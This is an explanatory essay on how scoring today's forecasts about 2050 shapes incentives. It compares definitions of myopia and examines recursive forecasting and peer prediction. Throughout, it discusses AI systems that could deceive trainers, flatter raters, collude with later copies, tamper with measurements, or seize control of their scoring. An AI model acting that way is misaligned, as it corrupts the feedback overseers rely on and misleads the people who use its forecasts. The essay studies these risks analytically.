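# Objectives scored now about the distant future

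## When an objective is scored and what it is about

Some objectives are about the distant future, but someone scores a person or machine on them today. For example, a client rates an adviser for a retirement plan as soon as the adviser presents it, and a company pays its manager based on today's share price, which reflects guesses about profits years away. Economists and forecasters have long dealt with such arrangements. AI safety researchers became interested in them more recently, because some had hoped that an AI system with no stake in the future would be safe.

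Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tom, both put a probability of 70% on their country having stopped issuing coins and banknotes by 2050. A panel of experts compares Ines's forecast with their own view this afternoon and pays her according to how closely the two match. Tom seals his forecast, and a notary pays him or his heirs in 2050, when anyone can check the outcome. Although the forecasts are identical, Ines benefits from finding out what the panel thinks, while Tom benefits from being right and could increase his payment by campaigning against cash over the next 24 years.

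The *scoring date* is when the score for an output, such as a forecast or a plan, becomes fixed. The *subject period* is the period the output is about. Ines and Tom have the same subject period, but their scoring dates are 24 years apart. Either the scoring date or the subject period can be near while the other is far off, though people easily confuse them because they fall close together in much ordinary work.

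| | About the near future | About the distant future |
|---|---|---|
| **Score comes soon** | A forecast of tomorrow's rain, which anyone can check tomorrow evening | A plan for a retirement thirty years off, which the client rates at the end of the meeting |
| **Score comes late** | An estimate of next year's income, which a tax inspector checks six years afterwards | A guess at a newborn's adult height, which the family checks eighteen years later |

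Only the retirement plan has a scoring date that comes before its subject period. In such cases the outcome has not happened yet, so the score has to be based on something else, such as a person's opinion, a model's estimate or a market price. Whoever or whatever sets the score is the *scorer*.

A few people instead wait for the outcome. In 2000 the scientists Steven Austad and Jay Olshansky bet $150 each on whether anyone born before 2001 will reach the age of 150. They put the money in a fund, and neither man is likely to live to collect it. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have tried combining early scoring with waiting. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, whose organisers plan to check predictions against events in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Participants could also earn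 bonuses for predicting one another's predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose scoring whole teams on how well they predict another team's view of the next 25 years, so that forecasters get results within days.

### Scores that reward honesty

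Tom's notary needs a rule for turning "70%" and a fact about 2050 into a sum of money. The best-known rule comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which was written for weather forecasters, who had argued for half a century about how to tell a good forecast from a bad one. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is usually the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the scorer adds up the squared differences for all of them. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes tournaments this would suit, football tournaments from the mathematics department at York where everyone submits probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each match.

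Take someone who really believes that an event has a 70% chance. The last column below weights the two possible penalties by that belief.

| Report | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For any report *p*, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)², so it is smallest when the person reports 70%. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

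A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score to someone who reports their true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well, as is the case with the Brier score. Such rules have spread well beyond weather forecasting, and economists now use them to elicit people's beliefs (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025).

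The guarantee applies to whatever the forecast is scored against. Suppose Ines thinks the probability is 70%, expects her panel to settle on 40%, and loses money equal to the squared gap between her number and theirs. She would expect to lose 0.09 by reporting 70% and nothing by reporting 40%. The formula still gives her a reason to report an honest opinion, but that opinion is about the panel. Karger and colleagues recognize this and try to design rules under which a forecaster's best guess about the other team matches their best guess about the truth.

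### Reward, episodes and the discount rate

In *reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high reward more likely. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, divides this process into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Many tasks break into *episodes*, such as single games of chess or single trips through a maze, and each episode starts afresh, regardless of how the last one ended. In these tasks, training aims to maximize the total reward over an episode.

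Rewards that come later can count for less. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 at once, nothing at the next step, and 10 at the step after that. With γ = 0.9 the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1, and with γ = 0 it is worth 1. The textbook calls an agent with γ = 0 "myopic". Economists use "discount rate" the other way round, so that a high rate means impatience.

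This kind of short-sightedness concerns when a reward arrives, whatever the reward is for. If Tom multiplies by 0.9 for each year of waiting, $100 in 2050 is worth about $8 to him now. If he multiplies by zero, it is worth nothing, and the reward gives him no reason to choose his number carefully. Ines's $100 arrives this afternoon, so it is worth $100 to her with either multiplier. Even with a multiplier of zero, she has good reason to think hard about 2050, or at least about what her panel thinks of it.

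AI assistants are often in Ines's position. Developers train them partly on *human ratings*. People grade or compare the assistant's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those grades, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The episode can be as short as one reply. A rater scores an answer about whether to keep working until 70 immediately, without having seen any of the retirement it concerns. Training on human reward and concern about its time horizon both predate today's chatbots. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* distinguished myopic agents, which discount future reward heavily, from agents that give it appreciable weight.

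Ratings can reward the wrong behavior. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sycophancy, where a model says what the user probably wants to hear. The paper adds that training only on immediate reward does not help, because a single flattering reply is rewarded immediately.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

*Myopic training* reinforces each action using only the feedback on that action, not rewards received later, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. A trained system has *myopic cognition* if it does not choose its outputs for their later consequences. Myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. Similarly, a garment worker on piece rates is paid for each shirt and not for anything that follows from it, but she may still be saving for a house.

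*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short-sighted agents could be safe, stresses this distinction. It argues that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. Several rival definitions exist, and they disagree about a forecaster like Ines. The essay also separates "reward", the number assigned in training, from "utility", which the agent is internally trying to maximise. Training controls the reward directly but shapes the utility only through the behaviour that the reward encourages, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own short-sighted method. It removes one incentive for long-range scheming, but if developers have also given the model a lasting "character", it may scheme for reasons that did not come from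 the reward.

Conversely, a system can think about the future and still be myopic, because thinking about the future is different from placing value on it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses chess to show this. A language model that predicts the next move in a strong player's game will probably have to work out how the opponent would respond several moves ahead, even if only the accuracy of that one prediction counts. A forecaster of 2050 has to think about the future too, but it is much harder to find out whether it also values that future.

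### Why indifference to the future seemed safe

*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the safety argument with a toy example. An agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that leaves the button alone gives up reward now for reward later. The essay describes deception as the same kind of trade-off, in which a system with its own aims behaves as its trainers like, at some sacrifice to those aims, until it is free to do otherwise. An agent that puts no weight on later episodes would press the button, and would seem to have no motive for this kind of deception. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes a similar case for *consequence-blind* systems, which choose outputs without regard to any effect those outputs have on the world. Such a system has no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off as a means to something else.

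The essay's standard example is a system that imitates what a human would do next, which is a task about the present. It is less clear that the argument applies to tasks about the future. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith points out that developers already set such tasks. A company training a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade, although the training may consist of short exchanges with users. He thinks that training models towards long-term goals makes them more likely to end up caring about what happens after the episode, even when the training episodes are short. If he is right, an early scoring date gives only partial protection.

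Carlsmith also gives the best reason not to give up on the idea. Suppose an AI cares only about the reward for its next suggestion, and its user wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. If the user can recognise a good next step when they see one, the AI's best route to immediate reward is to suggest good next steps, so the user may get a long-term result from a system with only short-term goals. The argument depends heavily on the user's ability to recognise good steps. If the AI can talk the user into rewarding bad plans, Carlsmith expects plans that look good and fail rather than plans for seizing power, which would make the system useless but not dangerous. He grants other doubts, including that developers may not know how to build a system with only short-term goals, and that somebody could fairly easily turn one into a dangerous long-term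 planner.

*Recursive forecasting*, by Arun, tells a fictional story set in 2032 about a model called Requiem, whose long-range forecasts are useless. Requiem makes superb forecasts a week or two ahead and very good ones a month ahead. But when asked in August about an election in November, it gives reasoning that is more polished than usual and gets the result wrong. In training, its developers had scored forecasts that came due within about a month against what actually happened, and had used a reward model to score longer ones immediately, based on how good they looked. Requiem could have done better on the election, but its training had never rewarded it for doing so. Developers could easily set up this arrangement by accident, because anyone who wants to train a model on distant questions this year needs scores before the outcomes are known.

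### Four questions to ask of a score

The answers to four questions determine whether a score given today about the distant future can be trusted, and whether it leaves the system with a stake in what happens next.

1. When does the score become fixed?
2. What period does the scored output concern?
3. Who or what fixes the score?
4. Can the system's own later effects change it?

Tom is scored in 2050 against the recorded fact about the years up to then, so a successful campaign against cash would win him his money. Ines is scored this afternoon by the panel on the same years, and such a campaign would not help her. She could still flatter the panel over lunch, and short-sightedness would not prevent this, because the lunch comes before the scoring.

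The fourth answer is the most likely to change after everyone has agreed on it. A panel can reopen its decision, and an employer can claw back a bonus. A developer can regrade last year's conversations based on what has happened since and train on the new grades.

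## A forecaster scored today on the year 2050: which definitions call it myopic

Suppose a company trains three copies of a forecasting model and asks each for the probability that its country will have stopped issuing coins and banknotes by 2050. All three give 70%. They differ only in how the company scores them.

- The *archive model* practised on old questions, such as whether a country would give up paper cheques between 1995 and 2020. A program compared each answer with the recorded outcome straight away.
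- The *panel model*, like Ines, gets its score this afternoon from experts who compare its number with their own.
- The *notary model*, like Tom, gets its score in 2050 from whoever opens the envelope.

Researchers use "myopic" in many senses, and each copy is myopic under some of them but not others. The verdicts below are about what each scoring method encourages. A trained model may still end up with other aims, like the garment worker who is saving for a house.

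### Counting in steps or in years

The simplest definition of myopia is a discount rate γ of zero, which *Open Problems with Myopia* calls "time-limited" myopia. The archive and panel models easily meet this definition because they receive their scores right after the forecast.

The notary model is harder to classify because γ applies once per step, and the designers decide what counts as a step. If the model makes one forecast and is then switched off for 24 years, the reward for that forecast counts as immediate, and γ = 0 leaves it unchanged. If the model makes another forecast every day in the meantime, the reward for the first one comes about 8,800 steps later, and γ = 0 reduces it to zero.

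Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has argued against myopic training, distinguishes *agent time*, which counts the system's own steps, from *world time*, which counts events in the outside world. His example is a debate in which two AI systems make a series of arguments and get a reward only after the last one. Each debater has to look several steps ahead in agent time. Ngo still classes the debate as myopic, because the reward doesn't depend on what the arguments cause in the wider world. A notary model that makes a single forecast is the reverse case, with one step in agent time and 24 years in world time. The 24 years matter more for safety, because they leave plenty of time for a campaign against cash.

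Another researcher, Abram Demski, proposed a more general scheme. The decisions and rewards are numbered in order, and *f*ₙ(*i*) is the weight that decision *n* gives to reward *i*. For each decision, the weights must add up to a finite total. Under *absolute* myopia, each decision gives weight only to its own reward, so *f*ₙ(*i*) is 1 when *i* = *n* and 0 otherwise. The table shows this and two other patterns, with the weights on rewards 1, 2 and 3 in order. A dash marks a reward that has already passed.

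| | Own reward only | Own reward and the next | Discounting at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision 1** | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| **Decision 2** | –, 1, 0 | –, 1, 1 | –, 1, 0.9 |

Demski's broader definition counts an objective as myopic if it is *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that its weights cannot be written as a function of *i* alone. In the middle column, the agent at decision 2 would swap a small reward 2 for a larger reward 3, but at decision 1 it gives reward 3 no weight and would prevent the swap if it could. The discounting column has no such conflict, because decision 2's weights are decision 1's divided by 0.9, and rescaling all of a decision's weights doesn't change the agent's choices. Even a very impatient agent with γ = 0.01 is therefore not myopic in this sense.

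The archive and panel models can be absolutely myopic, since each forecast has its own reward. So can the notary model if it only ever makes one forecast. If it takes other actions between the forecast and the reward, it has to give weight to a reward thousands of steps later when it makes the forecast. It may also give weight to that reward in its other decisions, including any decision to write newspaper columns arguing against cash.

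Absolute myopia doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent might see itself as one in a line of near-identical agents and reason that if it presses, its predecessor pressed too. Pressing would then get it 1 − 10 = −9 and holding back would get it 0, so it holds back to maximise its own score today. The essay therefore calls for a second kind of myopia, in how agents make decisions, so that they always defect against copies of themselves. *Non-myopia stories*, which collects ways a model might come to value the distant future, adds that training normally works against such cooperation because it reduces reward in the short run, but this pressure stops when training ends.

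### Where the episode ends

*Non-myopia stories* defines a myopic model as one that cares only about what happens in the current training episode. Applying this definition requires knowing where the episode ends, and Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at the end. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the results of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update could have responded to anything later.

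An agent can learn to give up reward today for the benefit of a later day, even when its training ignores later rewards. Carlsmith describes experiments from 2020 by Krueger and colleagues, in which an agent each day could take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If a day is the episode, the agent should take the point. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, which make well-rewarded actions more likely, did so. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, gave almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. An agent that keeps giving usually starts the day having just received 10 points, so the algorithm comes to associate giving with high reward.

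The panel model could have the same problem if it faces the same experts every month. Even if the company calls each forecast a separate episode, flattering the experts in March could make them score more generously in April, and some training methods would reinforce the flattery. The archive model doesn't have this problem, because flattery can't change old records. For the notary model, an incentivized episode that includes the reward lasts 24 years, so training can't finish before 2050.

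Carlsmith also considers a supervisor who is extremely good at predicting consequences. Suppose a model acts at time 1, the supervisor predicts at time 2 how many gold coins the action will have earned by time 5, and training updates the model at time 3. If the prediction is perfect, the update is the same as if training had waited until time 5 to count the coins. Carlsmith still says the incentivized episode ends before time 5, because he counts only effects that have actually happened, but he grants that developers could use short episodes this way to train a model with distant goals. A perfect panel that accounted for the effects of its own forecast would therefore give the panel model the same incentives as the notary model, 24 years earlier.

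Real panels are imperfect, and Carlsmith thinks this could make things worse. Predicted consequences are noisier than observed ones, so trainers find it harder to tell which long-term goal they are instilling. In this case, a model whose goal is to forecast 2050 accurately and a model whose goal is for 2050 to match its forecast can give the panel the same number.

### Thinking about 2050 without valuing it

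*How LLMs are and are not myopic* adds three more definitions. A model has *cognitive myopia* if it doesn't consider the future at all. It has *value myopia* if it places no value on future states or rewards, which for a predictor means that only the accuracy of its next prediction counts. The third definition is *consequence-blindness*, which the previous section explained.

A good long-range forecaster can't be cognitively myopic. Suppose two countries use cash equally often today, but one has just passed a law letting shops refuse it from 2030. The chance that cash disappears by 2050 might be 90% in that country and 50% in the other. A forecaster that doesn't work out what the law will do assigns 70% to both, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected Brier penalty on each forecast. The archive holds too few examples for a model to memorise that such laws come before the end of cash, so it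 has to reason about how the law will affect shops and how the shops will then affect banks.

Value myopia is a separate matter. The archive and panel models, like Ines, can have value myopia and still do all this reasoning, but the notary model, like Tom, can't.

It's hard to tell from behaviour which kind of myopia someone has, because poor foresight can look like impatience. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) studies perfectly patient agents who can make only noisy guesses about future events. A sensible agent adjusts a noisy guess towards what it already expected. The guess gets a weight of *v*/(*v* + *s*), where *v* is the variance of the agent's prior expectations and *s* is the variance of the noise. If the noise grows in proportion to the distance *t*, the weight becomes 1/(1 + α*t*) for some constant α. With α = 0.1 per year, a guess about an event 24 years away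 gets a weight of only 29%. An onlooker could easily conclude that someone who responds so little to news about 2050 doesn't care about it.

### How far ahead language models plan

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that language models aren't value-myopic, even though they learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It attributes this to the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of them. At each position in a text, a transformer can use what it computed at earlier positions. During training, an error at position 20 therefore produces corrections, called gradients, to the computation at position 5. These make that computation more useful for position 20, but possibly less useful for predicting token 6. For example, after the words "The Eiffel Tower", a model already retrieves the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

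Engineers can remove this incentive with *stop-gradients*, which let later positions read earlier ones but keep training corrections from flowing back to them. The 2023 essay describes an early test at the company Conjecture on four ordinary and four altered transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The team used the same data for all of them and tuned the settings separately for each design. The altered models did almost as well at the smallest size and fell further behind as size increased. The team had no figures to share, called the work informal and preliminary, and warned readers not to take it as strong evidence.

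Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured the effect in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They distinguished *pre-caching*, where a model computes something now that only helps later, from *breadcrumbs*, where the computation that helps now also happens to help later. They first built an artificial task whose answer often depended on transforming each of the previous ten inputs and summing the results. Ordinary transformers learned to transform the inputs in advance, but those trained with stop-gradients did little or no better than a model that always answers zero.

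On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a prediction loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with stop-gradients (lower is better). A version that could use nothing from earlier positions reached only 5.33, so most of the benefit of context came from breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, which fits the pattern from Conjecture.

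Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, look for plans inside trained models. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word internally, and that representation both causes the word and shapes the text leading up to it. They cite a 2025 study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" in advance, and when the researchers changed that representation, the words before the rhyme changed as well. Hanna and Ameisen ran simpler tests on open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom built the line towards it.

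A model may also carry information about a coming word without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in every other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models were still relying on the last word of the first line. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a tool for reading internal states may have learned to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model.

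Stories show a similar pattern at a larger scale. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 stories from four models and used the models' internal states to predict what kind of event would come next, such as a change in a relationship. These predictions were better than chance at least four events ahead, but their advantage over predictors given only the story so far was clear only for the next event.

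The study closest to forecasting is Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, from the machine-learning conference ICML. The team trained small add-ons for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The add-ons read a model's internal state at each point and predicted the coming tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer. One of the 12 tasks was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The add-on did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when its probability for the right answer jumped from 0.51 to 0.97. On most tasks, the add-on's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. On common-sense questions, it could partly predict the answer early, but those predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave with no reasoning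 at all. Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic" planning horizon.

That doesn't make such a model short-sighted about 2050, because its horizon is measured in tokens, which belong to agent time. A model with a two-token horizon can write that the law takes effect in 2030, read that sentence back and then write about what shops will do in 2031. The internal horizon may also lengthen. The 2026 experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in bigger models. Developers can also train directly for a longer horizon. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a method in which a model runs its internal states several steps forward before it writes anything, which improved its performance on puzzles such as Sudoku.

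### Goals about the forecast itself

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks even absolute myopia is too weak to prevent deception. He sorts agents by what their objectives are about. An agent whose objective is about the *state of the world* has reason to change the world. An agent whose objective is about its *own experience* might gather resources to run simulations of itself having that experience. Hubinger wants an objective purely about the agent's *own output*, regardless of what the output leads to. "Output" here has to mean the number the program returns, as a mathematical object, because the ink on the page or the charge in a memory chip is part of the world.

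Another researcher replied that anyone can turn a goal about the world into a goal about outputs. Suppose an agent wants cash to disappear by 2050, and publishing a forecast of 90% would frighten banks into closing cash machines. Suppose the chance that cash disappears is therefore 75% if the agent says 90%, and 65% if it says 30%. An agent that instead values the output "90%" at 0.75 and the output "30%" at 0.65 has a goal about outputs, but it behaves in exactly the same way. In general, if *U*(*w*) is the value of a world *w*, the value of an output *a* is its expected value, the sum of *P*(*w* | *a*) × *U*(*w*) over all worlds.

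To exclude such goals, Hubinger requires that the function of the output not depend on the output's consequences. He doesn't think the point is to require simple functions. The rewritten goal fails this condition because *P*(*w* | *a*) describes what the output brings about. The archive model's score passes because it is the squared gap between the forecast and a 0 or 1 that was settled years ago. The notary model's score has the same formula but fails, because the forecast may affect whether the outcome is 0 or 1.

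Whether the panel model passes depends on how the panel works. Suppose the experts commit to 40% before they see the forecast. The penalty is then (*a* − 0.4)², and the model passes because the score doesn't depend on the forecast's effects, even though the experts have thought hard about 2050.

Now suppose they read the forecast and its supporting argument first, and move their own estimate halfway towards it. The penalty for saying 70% falls from 0.09 to 0.0225. If the argument persuades them completely, the penalty is zero whatever the forecast, and the model's score depends entirely on how persuasive it is. This fails Hubinger's condition, even though the forecast changes their estimate the same day.

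The panel might instead rate how useful the forecast would be if the government published it, which requires the experts to predict the consequences themselves. *Non-myopia stories* calls such objectives "implicitly non-myopic" and gives the example of a programmer who rates each new software feature by guessing how many users it would attract. A model that learns to make the same guess and picks features accordingly is choosing them for effects that come long after the episode ends. Ngo goes further and argues that any immediate rating has an equivalent long-range reward.

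Consequence-blindness also depends on whether a model can influence the answers it is scored against. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, learning from existing human text encourages consequence-blindness because the model's outputs can't change that text. This no longer holds once developers train models on text that models wrote. The archive model is consequence-blind because its outputs can't change the archived answers, but it could stop being so if the company adds this year's questions to the archive next year and the model's published forecasts have changed some of the outcomes. A sealed card keeps the panel model consequence-blind too. Without the card, even a value-myopic model has Ines's reason to flatter the experts, and the notary model has Tom's reason to campaign.

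| Definition of myopia | Archive model | Panel model | Notary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero discount rate** | Yes: the score comes at once | Yes: the score comes at once | Only if it takes no other steps before the payout |
| **Absolute** (Demski) | Yes: each forecast has its own reward | Yes, if it doesn't court the panel for later rounds | Only if the forecast is its sole decision |
| **Dynamically inconsistent** (Demski) | Yes: each forecast ignores the other scores | Yes, on the same condition | No, if all its decisions weigh the payout alike |
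| **Agent time** (Ngo) | Yes: one step | Yes: one step | Yes, if the forecast is its only step |
| **World time** (Ngo) | Yes: no outside effect earns a reward | Yes, unless the panel rewards predicted effects | No: the reward depends on the next 24 years |
| **Intuitive episode** (Carlsmith) | Yes, if one question is an episode | Yes, if one forecast is an episode | Yes, but only because the company can call 24 years an episode |
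| **Incentivized episode** (Carlsmith) | Yes: it ends when the program checks the record | Yes, if nothing carries over between rounds | Only in name: it lasts until 2050 |
| **Objective about output alone** (Hubinger) | Yes: history has fixed the outcome | Only if the panel seals its number first and grades accuracy | No: the forecast can affect the outcome |
| **Cognitive myopia** | No: good forecasts need reasoning about the future | No, if the panel's own view rests on such reasoning | No: good forecasts need reasoning about the future |
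| **Value myopia** | Yes: only the immediate score counts | Yes: only this afternoon's score counts | No: it has to value a reward in 2050 |
| **Consequence-blindness** | Yes, unless its own forecasts shaped the archive | Only if the forecast can't sway the panel | No: it gains if the forecast comes true |

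## Scoring long-range forecasts before the outcome is known

A company that wants forecasts about 2050 can't wait to see whether they come true before scoring them, but a model graded immediately may learn only to sound right, like the fictional model Requiem. Arun uses Requiem's story to introduce *recursive forecasting*, a proposal that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026. The developers replace a three-month election forecast with a chain of one-month forecasts. In each forecast except the last, the model predicts what it will itself forecast a month later, and in the last it predicts the election result.

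| Date | What the model forecasts | What fixes the score |
|---|---|---|
| **7 August** | Its own September forecast | The September forecast, a month later |
| **7 September** | Its own October forecast | The October forecast, a month later |
| **7 October** | The election | The result, a month later |

No forecast waits more than a month for its score, and a month is a distance at which Requiem does good work.

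Suppose that in September the model assigns a 40% chance to its October forecast giving the challenger 75%, and a 60% chance to it giving her 25%. If the penalty is the squared gap between the September report and the October forecast, a report of *p* has an expected penalty of 0.4(*p* − 0.75)² + 0.6(*p* − 0.25)², which simplifies to (*p* − 0.45)² + 0.06. The best report is therefore 45%, with an expected penalty of 0.06. Reporting 25%, the likelier of the two October forecasts, has an expected penalty of 0.10. No report can avoid the 0.06, because it comes from news that nobody has in September.

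Working backwards from the end shows that the 45% is also the model's honest forecast of the election. In October the model is scored against the actual result with a proper scoring rule, so its best report is the probability it actually assigns. If that probability has a 40% chance of being 75% and a 60% chance of being 25%, the challenger's chance as seen from September is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25, which is the same 45%. The August forecast is then scored against an honest September forecast, so the same reasoning applies to it, and to a chain of any length. Game theorists call this *backward induction*.

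This scoring method depends on the election result. If the company scored the October forecast against a November forecast and never used the result, a model that forecast 80% every month would get a perfect score. A model that revised its forecast in response to news would keep getting penalties like the 0.06 above, so the chain would reward ignoring the news.

The chain also requires the model to care only about the score for its current forecast. Suppose the model said 45% in August and believes 75% in September. If it cares only about the September score, it reports 75%. If it also counts the August penalty, it minimises (*p* − 0.45)² + (*p* − 0.75)² and reports 60%, because a report closer to 45% reduces that penalty. In Demski's terms, honest reporting requires absolute myopia. Arun raises a related worry, that a model might collude with its later copies to make reward easier to get,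 but is unsure how serious it is.

Machine learning has used the same trick for a long time, under the name *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, a program moves its estimate for the current state, *V*(*s*), towards its estimate for the next one:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here α sets the size of the correction and *r* is any reward received along the way. For the election, *r* is 0 and γ is 1. With α = 0.1, a forecast of 45% rises to 48% if the next one is 75% and falls to 43% if it is 25%. Weighted by their chances, the two revised forecasts average 45%, so an honest forecast does not change on average. Temporal-difference learning makes a program better at estimating, but Arun assumes that the model can already forecast well, and hopes that explaining the arrangement to it will give it a reason to try, perhaps even before any training. The proposal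 includes no experiment.

People who run forecasting markets had earlier discussed a similar chain for human traders. This year's market would pay out based on next year's forecast, next year's market based on the forecast after that, and the last market based on the facts in 2050. One objection was that an ordinary market already works this way, because a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then. If too few people trade for this to work, nobody has much reason to trust next year's price either.

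### Where the chain can break

Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose the model has a hopeful bias and reports two percentage points above its best estimate of the next forecast. The October forecast is then two points too high, September's four and August's six. A forecast for 2050 with yearly links would be 48 points too high. Arun expects training to correct this, since each biased forecast misses the next one in a consistent direction. But a two-point bias adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the expected penalty at each link, compared with the 0.06 that honest news added in the example, so the correction could take very many questions.

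Some biases add error only once. A model that doesn't understand elections makes its error in the October forecast, and the earlier forecasts carry the same error without enlarging it. If Requiem aims to please its users more than to score well, changing the score won't help.

The final measurement must also be sound. Arun imagines asking an AI which technique for detecting misaligned AI systems will prove most effective, as measured on models that researchers deliberately made to misbehave. The forecaster would then score best by naming a technique that catches these models, even if it misses real misalignment. Arun calls this *measurement tampering*. The problem gets worse if developers train a second AI to earn good forecasts from the first, because the second AI learns to produce whatever will score well on the measurement. An AI might also take control of the scoring before the chain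 ends, so Arun would mostly use the method for events that resolve well before that could happen.

A published forecast can also sway the election. This problem affects every forecaster and is the subject of the next section. A chain of forecasts adds another incentive. Surprises lower the model's score, so anything that makes next month's forecast easier to predict raises it, and a model that acts in the world between forecasts has more ways to bring this about.

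Finally, the model has to believe that the company will carry out the scoring. If it suspects that this is only a test and no real scoring will follow, it goes back to giving whatever answer it thinks will impress a grader. If there is a 5% chance each year that the company drops the project, the chain has only a 29% chance of lasting the 24 years to 2050.

### Paying forecasters for agreeing with each other

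Economists have a family of methods, known as *peer prediction*, that compare forecasters' answers with one another instead of with the outcome. The danger is that everyone agrees on something worthless. *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) uses a mechanism that pays two people when their answers to the same question agree and fines them when their answers to different questions agree.

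Suppose half the questions on a list concern likely events and half unlikely ones, and two forecasters independently classify each question correctly 80% of the time. Their answers to the same question match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and their answers to two different questions match with probability 0.5, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average. If both answer "likely" to everything, their answers always match in both cases, so they earn nothing.

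In October 2018, Mandal and colleagues tested scoring forecasts before the outcome was known on 891 online workers, who spent a week forecasting 18 events such as football results and the price of bitcoin. One group got Brier-score payments at the end, another got daily peer-prediction payments, and a third got half of each. The fourth got the Brier payments plus a daily note telling them which quarter of the peer-prediction ranking they were in. Daily payments made people return and revise their forecasts more often, but didn't make them more accurate. The groups' average final scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726 (higher is better), with no significant differences. When the researchers pooled each group's forecasts, the two groups with daily payments did significantly worse on some kinds of question under some ways of pooling.

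Mandal and colleagues think the daily ranking would beat plain Brier scoring over a longer period, but that their experiment was too short to show it. Despite the paper's title, every question resolved within a week. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to AI, using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when the supervisor is weaker than the model, and reports that the method resists deception.

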